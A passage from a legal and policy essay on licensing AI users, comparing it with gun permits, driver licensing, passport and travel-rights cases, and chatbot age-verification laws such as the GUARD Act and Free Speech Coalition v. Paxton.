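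A New Jersey dispute most closely resembles what AI users fear from licensing. *Too Offensive to Own a Gun?* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, is challenging a subjective permit standard there. The group says officials have used the standard against people for offensive speech. If so, officials used their power over gun rights to punish people for exercising their right to free speech. An official who could read an applicant's chatbot conversations would have far more speech to use against that person.

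### Do purchase permits save lives?

A permit-to-purchase law requires people to get a permit, usually from the police or a sheriff, before buying a gun. The best-known studies are of Connecticut, which introduced such a law in 1995, and Missouri, which repealed one in 2007. No other state is an ideal comparison for either, so researchers used a method called synthetic control. For Connecticut, they took states whose laws had not changed and weighted them so that the states' combined homicide rate closely followed Connecticut's before 1995. They then used this combination to estimate what would have happened in Connecticut without the law. If Connecticut later had three gun homicides per 100,000 people and the combination had five, they would credit the law with a 40 per cent reduction.

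Kara Rudolph and colleagues estimated in 2015 that Connecticut's permit law reduced gun homicides by 40 per cent in its first ten years. They found no similar fall in killings without guns, which is what one would expect if the law was responsible. An earlier study, using a different statistical method, estimated that Missouri's repeal of its permit law raised gun homicides by about a quarter. In 2020 Alexander McCourt and colleagues applied synthetic control to both states with data up to 2017, and estimated a 28 per cent reduction in Connecticut and a 47 per cent increase in Missouri. They also found that background checks at the point of sale, without a permit requirement, had no consistent effect in the two states where they studied such checks.

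Critics such as the economist John Lott objected that the ten-year window in the Connecticut study made the law look more effective than it was, and the smaller later estimate partly supports them. The synthetic Connecticut also consisted mostly of Rhode Island, a small state where a few years of unusually high homicides could change the result. In the year of its repeal, Missouri also widened the right to use deadly force against intruders, which may have raised homicides by itself. Two states are too few to rule out such explanations. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* describes the general difficulty that researchers have only 50 states to compare and that gun homicides are statistically rare enough to make real effects hard to detect.

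RAND, an American research organisation, has reviewed this literature repeatedly since 2018, grading the evidence for each effect as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. Its 2020 edition found limited evidence that licensing reduces adult suicides, and The Trace (2024) reported the same grade for mass shootings in a later edition. The fifth edition covers 207 studies. RAND (2026) says it provides "increased confidence" that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides, but Napoletano (2026) reports in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* that the grade is still only "limited".

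RAND grades the evidence for permits cautiously, while County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* calls it "strong". The Second Amendment Foundation dismisses RAND's work as anti-gun and stresses that Arnold Ventures, a billionaire couple's philanthropy, funds it. But a reviewer with that bias would hardly have graded permits so cautiously. On the fairest reading, purchase permits probably prevent some killings, though how many is uncertain.

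A government proposing an AI licence would have even less evidence to offer. Researchers can count gun deaths and compare states that began or ended permit requirements in different years, but no comparable record exists for licensing chatbot users. The gun studies cannot substitute for one, because gun permits seem to work partly by delaying impulsive buyers and discouraging people from buying guns for others.

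### Huemer, LaFollette and the burden on everyone

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2003) argues in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* that people have a prima facie right to own guns, meaning a right that holds unless something weightier overrides it. He bases this right on the place guns have in their owners' lives and their value for self-defence. He imagines a killer entering a house where an accomplice holds the victim down. The accomplice commits a terrible wrong, and Huemer thinks it would be nearly as bad to take away a gun the victim was about to use. He compares a state that bans guns to that accomplice. He thinks a ban would be justified only if the harms of private ownership were at least several times the benefits, and that the harms are probably smaller than the benefits.

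Huemer argues against prohibition. A shall-issue licence leaves a qualified applicant armed, so his comparison with the accomplice applies only to people whom officials wrongly refuse or keep waiting. It is a good argument for quick decisions but a weak one against having any check, and the same is true for AI. A hospital that cannot get a tool to find the holes in its own network, while criminals use something similar, has a complaint much like the victim's. Most chatbot users are not defending themselves against anyone, but Huemer's other ground helps them, because a chatbot may matter as much to a student as a rifle does to a hunter. His requirement that harms greatly exceed benefits would rule out almost any ban on general-purpose AI, but it offers much less protection against a five-minute identity check, which takes away few of the benefits.

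*Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All* (2019), a reply to Huemer, argues that a gun policy respects people's right to security if it makes them safer on average. Since the government cannot know in advance who will need a gun, it can reasonably choose the rule that improves each person's expected safety, with exceptions for special circumstances where feasible. This is a strong answer on self-defence, because a person who wants a gun for protection has no obvious reason to reject a rule that leaves her better protected. It works less well for AI, because a rule that made everyone slightly safer from hackers might still reduce their privacy or take away a useful way to learn, and average safety does not measure those losses.

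In *Gun Control*, LaFollette (2000) asks who may own which guns, and under what conditions, and distinguishes banning particular guns from restricting the rest. He treats gun ownership as at most a derivative right, one that matters because it serves other interests, and describes guns as inherently dangerous because they are designed to cause harm. A state may therefore control them more tightly than it controls other things that sometimes kill people, such as cars.

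By that standard, an AI model built to write attack code is a reasonable candidate for licensing, while a chatbot that mostly drafts letters is not. But LaFollette's argument also helps those who want to restrict AI, because on most accounts the right to use a chatbot is also derivative, since people value chatbots for what they help them do.

LaFollette proposed strict liability rather than a handgun ban. Gun owners would be liable, without proof of carelessness, for harm that anyone does with their guns, and he suggested compulsory insurance. Under a similar rule for AI, careful users would not have to ask permission. But the rule would do little against a foreign hacker whom nobody can sue, and enforcing it would still require knowing who had used the tool, which calls for something like Mill's register.

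None of these arguments implies that it is always unjust to burden everyone because of a few. They do suggest that the burden on each innocent person must be small compared with the danger, and that the burden is easier to defend when the check can identify the dangerous few. Checking criminal records gives some indication of who may misuse a gun, but checking passports reveals hardly anything about who will misuse a chatbot.

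### What the comparison leaves out

Guns and AI differ in ways that favour opponents of AI licensing. A person refused a gun loses one ability, however important, while a person refused a general-purpose AI system may lose help with work, study, translation and private questions. Many of those uses are expressive, and American courts apply a stricter rule to permits for speech, as the encryption cases showed. American law also has a long tradition of disarming dangerous people but no comparable tradition of keeping them away from books.

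A dealer can also check a gun licence at the point of sale, before handing over a physical object with a serial number. Each additional buyer needs another gun. Downloaded model weights have no such checkpoint, since anyone can copy them for almost nothing. Hosted systems have accounts, but a verified user can secretly resell access to hundreds of people, whereas a straw purchaser, who buys guns for someone else, must obtain each gun separately.

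A gun dealer must also either sell a gun or refuse the sale, while an AI company can refuse a dangerous request and still answer the same user's harmless ones. This ability and the power to close accounts weaken the case for screening every user before granting access.

### Fixed criteria and open discretion

Supporters of AI licensing can fairly cite guns as proof that a protected right can coexist with a permit, but opponents can cite *Bruen* to show that the permit must not depend on an official's opinion of the applicant. OpenAI's practice of weighing an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field resembles New York's proper-cause requirement, because both can reject a competent, honest person for not being special enough. The Second Amendment does not bind OpenAI, and no court would apply *Bruen* to a chatbot. But a legislature that wrote such a test into law would copy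 the feature of New York's system that the Court condemned. Anthropic's published list of credentials is a better starting point, as long as the licensor must approve everyone who meets it.

A rule can use objective criteria and still be unfair. Nationality is an objective criterion, so the June 2026 order would have met the footnote's standard even though nationality had little to do with the danger. Maryland's age limit and fingerprint requirement are at least aimed at people whom the law already forbids to have guns.

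Delay also matters more with AI. A thirty-day wait may be tolerable for a handgun licence that lasts ten years, but a student with an essay due on Friday would lose the whole benefit of an AI tool, and a company under cyberattack could not wait a month. A limit of a day or two would be a closer equivalent for most uses, with longer reviews only for the most dangerous abilities.

Fixed criteria also have a safety drawback. RAND found supportive evidence, its highest grade, that shall-issue laws for carrying concealed guns increase homicides and other violent crime. States usually adopted those laws in place of stricter ones, so the discretion that the Court distrusts may have kept some guns off the street. A government that licensed AI tools by checklist should expect to approve a few people whom a careful official would have refused. That risk is well worth accepting for a chatbot, since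 most of the people refused would be harmless. For a tool that can break into a power grid, the risk is a reason to require more evidence from each applicant and to give anyone refused a prompt appeal.

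## Driver licences and the right to travel

Americans have a constitutional right to travel, yet every state makes them pass a test before they may drive alone. The driving licence is in effect a shall-issue permit, and few people think it violates their rights. Supporters of AI licensing can fairly ask why using a chatbot should be treated differently. The answer depends on how courts reconciled driver licensing with the right to travel, and on what a driving test measures.

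### A right to travel without a right to drive

The US Supreme Court gave its fullest defence of travel in a passport case, *Kent v. Dulles* (1958). The artist Rockwell Kent wanted to visit England and attend a meeting of the World Council of Peace in Helsinki. The State Department asked him to swear whether he had ever been a Communist, and when he refused on principle, it stopped considering his passport application. The Court ruled for him by five votes to four. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that going abroad could matter to a person as deeply as choosing what they eat, wear and read. He described the passport's crucial function as "control over exit", because Congress had made it illegal to leave the country without one during a declared emergency.

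Douglas held only that Congress had not authorised the Secretary of State to refuse citizens passports because of their beliefs or associations, and he left open how far Congress could restrict travel. The dissenters thought Congress had approved refusals on security grounds, which officials had made in peacetime as well as in war. Six years later, in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the Court struck down a law that expressly denied passports to members of Communist organisations, noting that refusal effectively prohibited most travel abroad.

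The leading modern US case on the right to travel is *Saenz v. Roe* (1999). California had limited new residents' welfare payments for their first year to what their previous state would have paid, so a family of three from Louisiana would have received $190 a month instead of $641. The Supreme Court struck down the limit by seven votes to two. It held that the right to travel lets citizens enter and leave other states, protects them from hostile treatment while they visit, and entitles those who settle to the same treatment as other residents. It also repeated an earlier statement that the right holds against private interference as well as government action, which makes it broader than the First Amendment in that respect. But the right concerns movement between states and would not help someone whose AI account a company had closed.

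The driving licence developed alongside the right to travel. In July 1910, less than a month after Maryland's first comprehensive motor vehicle law took effect, John Hendrick drove there from his office in Washington in an unregistered car. A justice of the peace fined him $15. The same law required drivers to buy a $2 licence, which the state could revoke for cause. In *Hendrick v. Maryland* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld the law because cars brought "constant and serious dangers to the public" and wore out roads that Maryland had paid for. It distinguished regulating dangerous machines from Nevada's earlier tax on people leaving the state. The Court's summary of the 1910 law mentions no driving test, but by the time of *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920) the state was testing drivers' competence before licensing them.

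Under Hendrick v. Maryland, a government can license drivers because cars are dangerous and because the state builds the roads. Both reasons are weaker for AI. A model that writes exploits is dangerous in something like the sense the Court meant, but a chatbot that drafts letters is not. Private companies own the servers that run Claude and ChatGPT. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home is more like a farmer driving a tractor around his own field, though an attack launched from a home computer can reach other people's property.

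*Miller v. Reed* (1999) settled whether the right to travel includes a right to drive, at least for the western states. Donald Miller had held a California licence for 23 years when the state refused to renew it because he would not give his social security number. He believed that using one number to identify a person everywhere was close to a sin. The Ninth Circuit held that the state had not violated his right to travel, because it had denied him only "a single mode of transportation". He could still travel by bus, train or plane, or in a car that someone else drove. The court quoted an earlier decision that it is unfortunate, but not unconstitutional, that a poor man has to walk while a rich man takes a limousine.

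In *The Fundamental Right to Free Movement*, Smith Drelich (2023) argues from English and American history that the right is broader than this and covers everyday movement too, including "a pleasant walk around the block". On that view, a court would have more reason to consider how losing a licence affects someone's daily life, including how they would get to work, which the Ninth Circuit did not ask in Miller's case.

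### Is AI one means among many?

Miller's case suggests judging AI licensing by what a refused person can still do. Being refused under a rule that covers one model resembles losing a driving licence. When the June 2026 order shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, customers could still use Anthropic's older models and its rivals' products. A rule that covered every capable chatbot would be much closer to a passport requirement, because a refused user would have no other provider.

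Even then, a government could reply that people wrote letters, studied and programmed before chatbots existed. For many purposes that is still a good answer, since a student can read a textbook and a small business can pay an accountant. But these substitutes may take far more time or money than the tool, and people who can't afford them will feel the loss most. Relying on a licensed friend also works less well for AI than for driving. A friend can drive Miller to the shops without learning much about him, but a friend who puts his medical questions to a chatbot learns what they are.

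AI could also become necessary in the way cars did. As more people drove, shops and jobs moved to places that were hard to reach on foot, and people without cars were worse off than before anyone had one. If employers come to expect the output of a worker with a coding agent, or public offices replace their staff with chatbots, the older ways of doing things will still exist but will no longer be practical. Miller's rule is poorly suited to this kind of change because it considers whether alternatives exist, not whether they are any good. The Supreme Court called car travel "a basic, pervasive, and often necessary mode of transportation" in *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), twenty years before Miller lost.

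The argument from alternatives is even weaker when a person uses AI to express or receive ideas. Judge Fletcher rejected it in the Bernstein case, where the government could have said that cryptographers were free to write in English instead of code. AI is probably still one of several means available to most ordinary users, which supports licensing particular dangerous tools much better than licensing chatbots in general.

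### Hearings and roadside checks

Drivers have important protections even though they have no constitutional right to drive. The leading case concerned a clergyman who drove between the three rural communities he served in Georgia. In 1968 a five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car, and her parents claimed $5,000 in damages. He was uninsured, so Georgia told him to deposit the $5,000, obtain a release from the parents or lose his licence. At his hearing, the state refused to consider evidence that the accident was not his fault.

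In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia had to consider an uninsured driver's evidence that he was not at fault in an accident before it suspended his licence. Justice Brennan reasoned that a licence, once issued, "may become essential in the pursuit of a livelihood", and that the state could not avoid a hearing by calling the licence a privilege instead of a right. The hearing could be brief, and Georgia had to ask only whether there was a reasonable possibility that a court would hold the driver liable.

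The Court allowed exceptions to this protection in emergencies, and in 1977 it let Illinois suspend drivers with repeated traffic convictions before any hearing, as long as they could have one afterwards. Courts had already convicted those drivers, whereas nobody with authority to suspend the clergyman had asked whether he was to blame.

Bell's case is more useful to opponents of AI licensing than any claim that access to AI is a fundamental right, because even if they lost that argument, users could still be entitled to a hearing. If a state suspended a user over a suspicious conversation, the meaning of the conversation would often be in dispute, as fault often is after a car accident. The state should therefore hear from the user before suspending the account, unless the account appears to be part of an attack in progress. This protection binds only the state, so it does not cover users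 removed by a company's own mistake, as some of OpenAI's vetted members were.

In *Prouse*, the Court held by eight votes to one that police may not stop a driver to check a licence and registration unless they reasonably suspect a violation. A Delaware patrolman had stopped a car in 1976 without having seen a violation or received a complaint, and found marijuana on the floor. The Court left states free to question every driver at a roadblock, because that does not depend on an individual officer's discretion.

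The majority doubted that random stops did much good. Most drivers have licences, so the police would have to stop many people to find one without, and they were more likely to find unlicensed drivers among those who broke traffic rules. Justice William Rehnquist, the lone dissenter, replied that the point of a licence is to keep bad drivers off the road before they cause harm. He wrote that his colleagues would apparently prefer to check licences "as the wreckage is being towed away". He also mocked the idea that a stop becomes acceptable if everyone is stopped together.

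For AI, an automated filter that screens every request resembles the roadblock, while an official who opens a particular person's chat history out of curiosity resembles the patrolman. The filter is more intrusive than the roadblock, however, because it reads everything the user writes, whereas an officer at a roadblock looks at a driver's papers. Rehnquist's objection is strong for tools that could damage a hospital or a power grid, where waiting for a visible violation could be disastrous, but weak for a chatbot that mostly helps with homework.

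### What graduated licensing achieves

Driver licensing has much better evidence behind it than any scheme for licensing AI users. The best-studied version is graduated licensing, which New Zealand introduced in 1987 and every US state has adopted in some form. Learners first drive under supervision. After passing a road test they may drive alone, but usually not late at night or with several teenage passengers until they get a full licence.

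Cochrane's *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, a 2011 systematic review, covered 34 studies. In the five that measured all crashes among 16-year-olds relative to population, the median fall in the first year was 15.5 per cent (range 8 to 27). Crashes causing injury fell by a median of 21 per cent (range 2 to 46). The reviewers did not pool the results because the studies differed too much, and they could not tell which parts of the schemes mattered most. According to *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, a 1999 review found no reduction, but that review covered only seven studies.

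Some of the benefit of driver licensing comes from keeping young people off the road. In *Teenagers*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Weast reports that raising the licensing age from 16 to 17 is associated with a 13 per cent lower rate of fatal crashes among 15- to 17-year-olds. Teenage crash deaths in the US halved between 1996 and 2024, from 5,819 to 2,899, but other changes, such as safer cars, probably contributed too.

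*Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to isolating skill. It followed 136,643 people under 25 who first took Ohio's road test in 2018. Applicants under 18 had to hold a learner's permit for six months, take 24 hours of classes and eight hours of professional lessons, and practise for another 50 hours. Older applicants could skip all of this. Drivers licensed at 16 had 19 per cent fewer crashes in their first year than those licensed at 18, after adjusting for neighbourhood income and test performance. Each failed road test was associated with 8 per cent more crashes, which suggests that the test measures something relevant to safety.

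The training may not explain the difference between age groups, however. Drivers licensed between 21 and 24 were exempt from it too, yet they crashed about as rarely as the 16-year-olds. Weast notes that evaluations of high school driving courses show little or no reduction in crashes, and that skid training seems to make young men crash more, perhaps because it makes them overconfident. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a randomised trial of 999 learners in Pennsylvania, designed to settle the question.

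The test also burdens applicants from poor neighbourhoods more than others. In Ohio, 38.5 per cent of applicants from the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods failed at the first attempt, compared with 25.4 per cent from the richest tenth. This gap is easier to justify because drivers from the poorest neighbourhoods also crashed more often. An AI test with the same pattern would need similar evidence.

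### Competence and intent

Driving tests work, to the extent they do, because most crashes are accidents. Learners want to drive safely but lack the skill, so the state can help by requiring more practice. Most of the AI misuse that worries governments, however, is deliberate. A fraudster forging a letter from a bank, or a hacker trying to break into a company's network, would pass a competence test, perhaps more easily than a retired teacher trying a chatbot for the first time. The test would therefore exclude some harmless beginners but not skilled criminals, and it might teach a few of those criminals to use the tool better.

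A competence test makes more sense where the danger is carelessness. Someone who gives a coding agent access to a company's live database can accidentally destroy records, so an employer could reasonably ask for training first. This supports rules for particular jobs, much as a bus driver needs more than an ordinary licence, but it doesn't support testing everyone who opens an account.

The staged design of graduated licensing may carry over to AI better than the driving test. A provider could give new users limited abilities and add more as they build up a clean record. This would stop impulsive misuse and make banned accounts harder to replace. But good conduct is easier to fake than driving skill, because a patient criminal could make only harmless requests for six months.

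### Using the licence to collect debts

California wanted Miller's social security number for reasons unrelated to his driving. It used the numbers to trace people who owed child support, taxes or fines, and Miller owed none of these. In *Tolces v. Trask* (1999), a California appeals court upheld the suspension of a father's licence over unpaid child support. It reasoned that losing a licence "for whatever reason" only limits a person's choice of transport. In *Eunique v. Powell*, the Ninth Circuit also let the government deny a passport to a mother who owed child support, though she argued that the debt had too little to do with foreign travel.

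Suspension for unpaid fines affected far more people. The Washington Post estimated in 2018 that more than seven million Americans might have lost their licences over court or administrative debts. Suspension can make these debts harder to pay, because it can stop people from driving to work. Six Oregonians on very low incomes challenged their state's system, which suspended licences over unpaid traffic fines without asking whether the driver could afford them. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case in *Mendoza v. Strickler* (2022). According to Willamette Law Online's *Mendoza v. Strickler* (2022), the court reasoned that a state need not let people escape punishment because they cannot pay, and may choose penalties milder than prison.

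Reform came from legislatures instead. California stopped suspending licences for unpaid traffic fines in 2017, and Oregon had repealed its system by the time the court ruled.

An AI licence would give governments a similar hold over people. If chatbots became as useful as cars, threatening to cut off access would be an effective way to collect fines, and officials could cite *Tolces* to argue that the debtor still had other ways to write a letter. The due process rule in Bell's case would not prevent this, because officials can prove at a hearing that someone owes money without showing that the debt has anything to do with safety. Legislators who license AI users should therefore list the grounds for refusal and suspension in the statute, limit them to misuse of the tool, and bar other agencies from using licensing records to trace debtors.

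## Age checks for chatbots and the right to receive information

Many American legislators want to make age a condition of using chatbots. Unlike a driving test, this is a condition that a fifteen-year-old cannot meet sooner by practising. The *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act*, a US Senate bill (S. 3062) known as the GUARD Act, would make adults prove their age before using some chatbots. Opponents argue that the First Amendment protects people who read and listen as well as people who speak, and that readers should not have to prove their age first. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected that argument for pornography. Whether it still works for chatbots depends on what users are reading and on whether a chatbot's replies count as speech.

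### What the GUARD Act requires

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the original bill in October 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would have covered nearly every chatbot, so even someone who used ChatGPT only to convert recipes would have had to go through an age check. Companies would have had to freeze all existing accounts on the day the law took effect and restore each one only after its owner proved their age. Minors could still have used ordinary chatbots, because the bill banned them only from "AI companions".

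The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill before sending it to the full Senate. The new text keeps the frozen accounts and the ban on minors, but it applies the age check only to companions. It defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction with the user. A chatbot can do this by showing lasting affection or engaging in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user", or by keeping up a persona and presenting itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

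An app that sells simulated girlfriends plainly fits this definition, but a general-purpose chatbot is harder to place. A man who tells Claude about his divorce has made an emotional disclosure, and a sympathetic reply might count as emotional interaction. Anthropic could argue that one such conversation does not make Claude a companion. But a company that guesses wrong risks a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, up from $100,000 in the original bill. The safest course would be to check every user's age, a result the committee had apparently tried to avoid.

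Under the bill, a company could check a user's age with a government ID, with age information that a bank, an app store or the maker of the user's operating system already holds from an earlier ID check, or with any other "commercially reasonable" method that can tell whether someone is an adult. Asking for a date of birth would not be enough. The company would have to repeat the check periodically. It could collect only the data it needed and could not sell or share it, but it could keep the data for as long as compliance reasonably required, with no fixed time limit.

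The US Attorney General could sue companies that broke these rules, and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop them. The bill also creates criminal offences, with fines of up to $250,000, for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to commit suicide or violence. These offences cover all chatbots, which gives every provider another reason to check its users' ages. Parents could not give permission for a child to use a companion, and the bill provides no appeal for adults wrongly classified as minors.

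The committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, as Senator Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Medill News Service gave the vote as 22–0. The committee reported the bill on 11 May. According to the payments news site PYMNTS, the bill was still awaiting consideration by the full Senate in mid-2026, and a companion measure was before the House.

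### Narrower rules in the House and the states

The House passed its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. The package requires age verification on pornographic websites. IAPP's *A view from DC*, which described the package at the committee stage, reports that its chatbot provisions instead require transparency, breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use and mental health safeguards. Several senators called the House package "toothless", and in August a Senate committee advanced four rival proposals, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

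Most states also do not require proof of age. By September 2026, twelve had passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that most of the protections for minors apply only when a provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. But Colorado and Georgia require commercially reasonable methods of estimating age, and California's newer child-safety laws also extend age checks to chatbots.

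Georgia's *Senate Bill 540*, which takes effect in July 2027, is the most carefully limited of these laws. It requires a company to check a user's age only before opening a feature that may generate sexually explicit content, so adults can use other features without proving their age. The method must be proportionate to the risk. The company may not use the data it collects for the check for anything else, and must normally delete it within 24 hours.

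### A right to read without asking

American courts protect the audience for speech as well as the speaker. The case closest to an age check is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A 1962 law required the Post Office to hold unsealed mail from abroad that officials classed as "communist political propaganda". The Post Office sent the addressee a card and delivered the mail only if the addressee returned it to request delivery. Corliss Lamont, who published pamphlets, sued after officials held back a copy of the *Peking Review*.

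Addressees notified by the Post Office only had to return a card, without giving a reason, but doing so revealed what they wanted to read. The Supreme Court struck the law down without a dissent. Justice William O. Douglas objected that addressees had to perform an official act before exercising a First Amendment right. He expected the requirement to deter people, especially those with sensitive jobs, such as a teacher without tenure who would have to ask the government for literature it had condemned.

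In a separate opinion, Justice William Brennan wrote that a marketplace of ideas would be barren if it "had only sellers and no buyers". He noted that the senders might have no First Amendment rights, since foreign governments had produced some of the material, but said this did not matter because the addressees were asserting their own rights. His opinion is a starting point for arguing that a chatbot's users have rights even if the chatbot has none.

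Four years later the Court extended the principle in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Police with a warrant to search Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of film, and Georgia convicted him of possessing obscene material. The justices reversed the conviction. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the Constitution protects "the right to receive information and ideas", whatever their social worth, and that a state could not tell a man alone in his house what to read or watch.

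*Stanley* is less useful to chatbot users than it sounds, because the decision rested heavily on the privacy of the home. In 1971 the Court refused to infer from it a right to sell or mail obscene material to willing adults. *Stanley* would most help someone running an open-weight model on a home computer. A person who sends questions to a company's servers is closer to Lamont, who wanted material that had to reach him through a system others controlled.

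Lamont's card differs from an age check in two important ways, however. Officials singled out Lamont's mail because they disliked its politics, whereas the GUARD Act's sponsors want to keep children away from a type of product. And Lamont's card went to the government, while proof of age goes to a company or its contractor. The second difference is smaller than it looks, since the government can subpoena a company's records. An adult might also hesitate to prove their identity to an app that simulates romance, for much the same reason as the teacher who wanted the *Peking Review*.

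### How the Court decided the Texas case

The Supreme Court dealt with that kind of hesitation in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided on 27 June 2025. The Texas law at issue applies to commercial websites if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. These sites must confirm that each visitor is at least 18, using a digital ID, a government ID or transactional data such as mortgage or employment records. Neither the site nor any contractor that checks ages for it may keep the identifying information. A trade association for the pornography industry challenged the law.

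Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, began with a rule from 1968 that a state may stop shops from selling children sexual material that is obscene for children, even though adults have a right to buy it. He reasoned that this power includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, and that asking for proof of age is one of them, as it is for alcohol and tobacco. In his view, adults therefore have no First Amendment right to see this material without first proving their age, and any burden on them is incidental to the restriction on children.

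That conclusion determined the level of scrutiny. Thomas thought the appeals court's rational-basis review was too weak because adults have a right to the material. He thought strict scrutiny was too harsh because laws rarely survive it, so applying it would endanger age checks in ordinary shops. Earlier decisions had applied strict scrutiny to federal laws against online pornography, but he read those laws as bans on speech between adults rather than as age checks. He applied intermediate scrutiny, and the Texas law passed easily. Protecting children was plainly an important interest, websites already used the methods Texas had listed, and the state did not have to prove that no milder method would work. It also did not matter that Texas had left out search engines and social media, where children also find pornography.

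Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissented. She argued that the law covers websites because of what they publish and makes adults prove their age before they can see protected speech. The Court had applied strict scrutiny to four similar laws, and she saw no reason to treat this one differently. Kagan accepted that Texas had a compelling interest and thought the law might survive strict scrutiny, but she would have made the state show that it could not protect children equally well with less burden on adults. She also rejected the comparison with showing ID in a shop, because a clerk glances at a driving licence and hands it back, while a website receives a record that links a person to their taste in pornography.

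The dissent's account of the burden is better. Thomas reached intermediate scrutiny partly by defining the adult's right as one that never included avoiding the age check, and a legislature could defend almost any condition that way. His account of tradition is stronger, since shops asked for proof of age long before the internet and few people considered this censorship.

### Beyond sexual material

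*Paxton* depends on a narrow category of speech that the state may keep from children. In 2011 the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that a state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. If a state may not keep children from a book, it cannot use protecting them to justify checking the age of adults who want to buy it. On this reasoning, *Paxton* would support Georgia's age check for sexually explicit features, but it gives much less support to the GUARD Act, which would ban a sixteen-year-old from using a companion chatbot that never mentions sex.

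Social media laws, which also cover mostly non-sexual speech, are the nearest test of how far lower courts will extend the ruling. In April 2026 a court blocked an Arkansas law that included age checks, in a case brought by NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies. Biometric Update's *NetChoice wins in Arkansas but faces forever war against age assurance* quotes the court's conclusion that most of the First Amendment challenges would probably succeed "even under intermediate scrutiny".

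Other decisions went against NetChoice without settling the question. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce an age-verification law while a lawsuit continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit declined to hold that a California rule requiring platforms to estimate children's ages was invalid on its face. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) quotes the panel as limiting its ruling to "the record before us".

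In response to the Mississippi order, the social platforms Bluesky and Nextdoor said they would block all internet addresses in the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). Even adults with valid driving licences lost access, which legislators may not have intended. A small chatbot company might make the same choice if the GUARD Act exposed it to a $250,000 penalty for each mistake.

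### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

All these cases involved people speaking to other people. If a chatbot's output is not speech, a court may have no reason to apply intermediate scrutiny to an age check, let alone strict scrutiny.

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argued that free-speech law should protect AI output. They relied on the rights of the company that trains a model to answer in certain ways, and of the people who use it, rather than any rights of the software. They put more weight on the users, who have an interest in receiving what the model writes, as Lamont did in receiving foreign propaganda. Users also speak through the model when they draft a speech or a pamphlet with it. The ordinary exceptions to free speech, such as liability for defamation, would still apply.

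Peter Salib, also a law professor, replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no one with rights is communicating when ChatGPT produces text. A video game carries its designers' message, he argued, but developers build a language model to produce almost any text, including ideas they have never thought of and would reject. Its answers are therefore not the developers' speech, just as a child's remarks are not the parents' speech. They are not the user's speech either, because asking a question is not the same as speaking the answer. Salib worried that courts applying strict scrutiny would strike down laws against catastrophic misuse, such as help with weapons. He would still give some protection to listening and to tools that help people speak, but less than to speech itself.

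The main question is whether a listener has rights when there is no speaker. In a 1976 case about advertising drug prices, the Supreme Court held that consumers could claim a right to receive the advertisements, but it also wrote that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker". Salib can point to that sentence. Foreign propaganda, too, had human speakers, though they may have lacked constitutional rights. But a machine-written summary of court rulings can inform a voter as well as a journalist's can. If listeners are protected because they need information to think and vote, it is hard to see why the absence of a human author should remove that protection.

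Salib's argument seems stronger against the claims of AI companies than against those of users, and an age check affects users most directly. The check also stops them from writing to the chatbot until they prove their age, and the words a user types are her own under any theory. The reply that she has other ways to write is weak if she uses the chatbot to work out what she thinks.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

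An American court has confronted the question in only one prominent case about companion chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, including one modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants moved to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbots' words were protected speech and comparing them to films, songs and video games whose makers courts had refused to hold liable for a suicide.

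On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that Character.AI's output is speech at that stage, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform that leaves its decisions to AI is still expressing anything. Conway also allowed claims about defects in the app's design rather than the ideas in the conversations.

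Conway found only that the defendants had not yet shown that the First Amendment protects chatbot output, and she accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. She therefore left open the users' claim, which is the more persuasive one.

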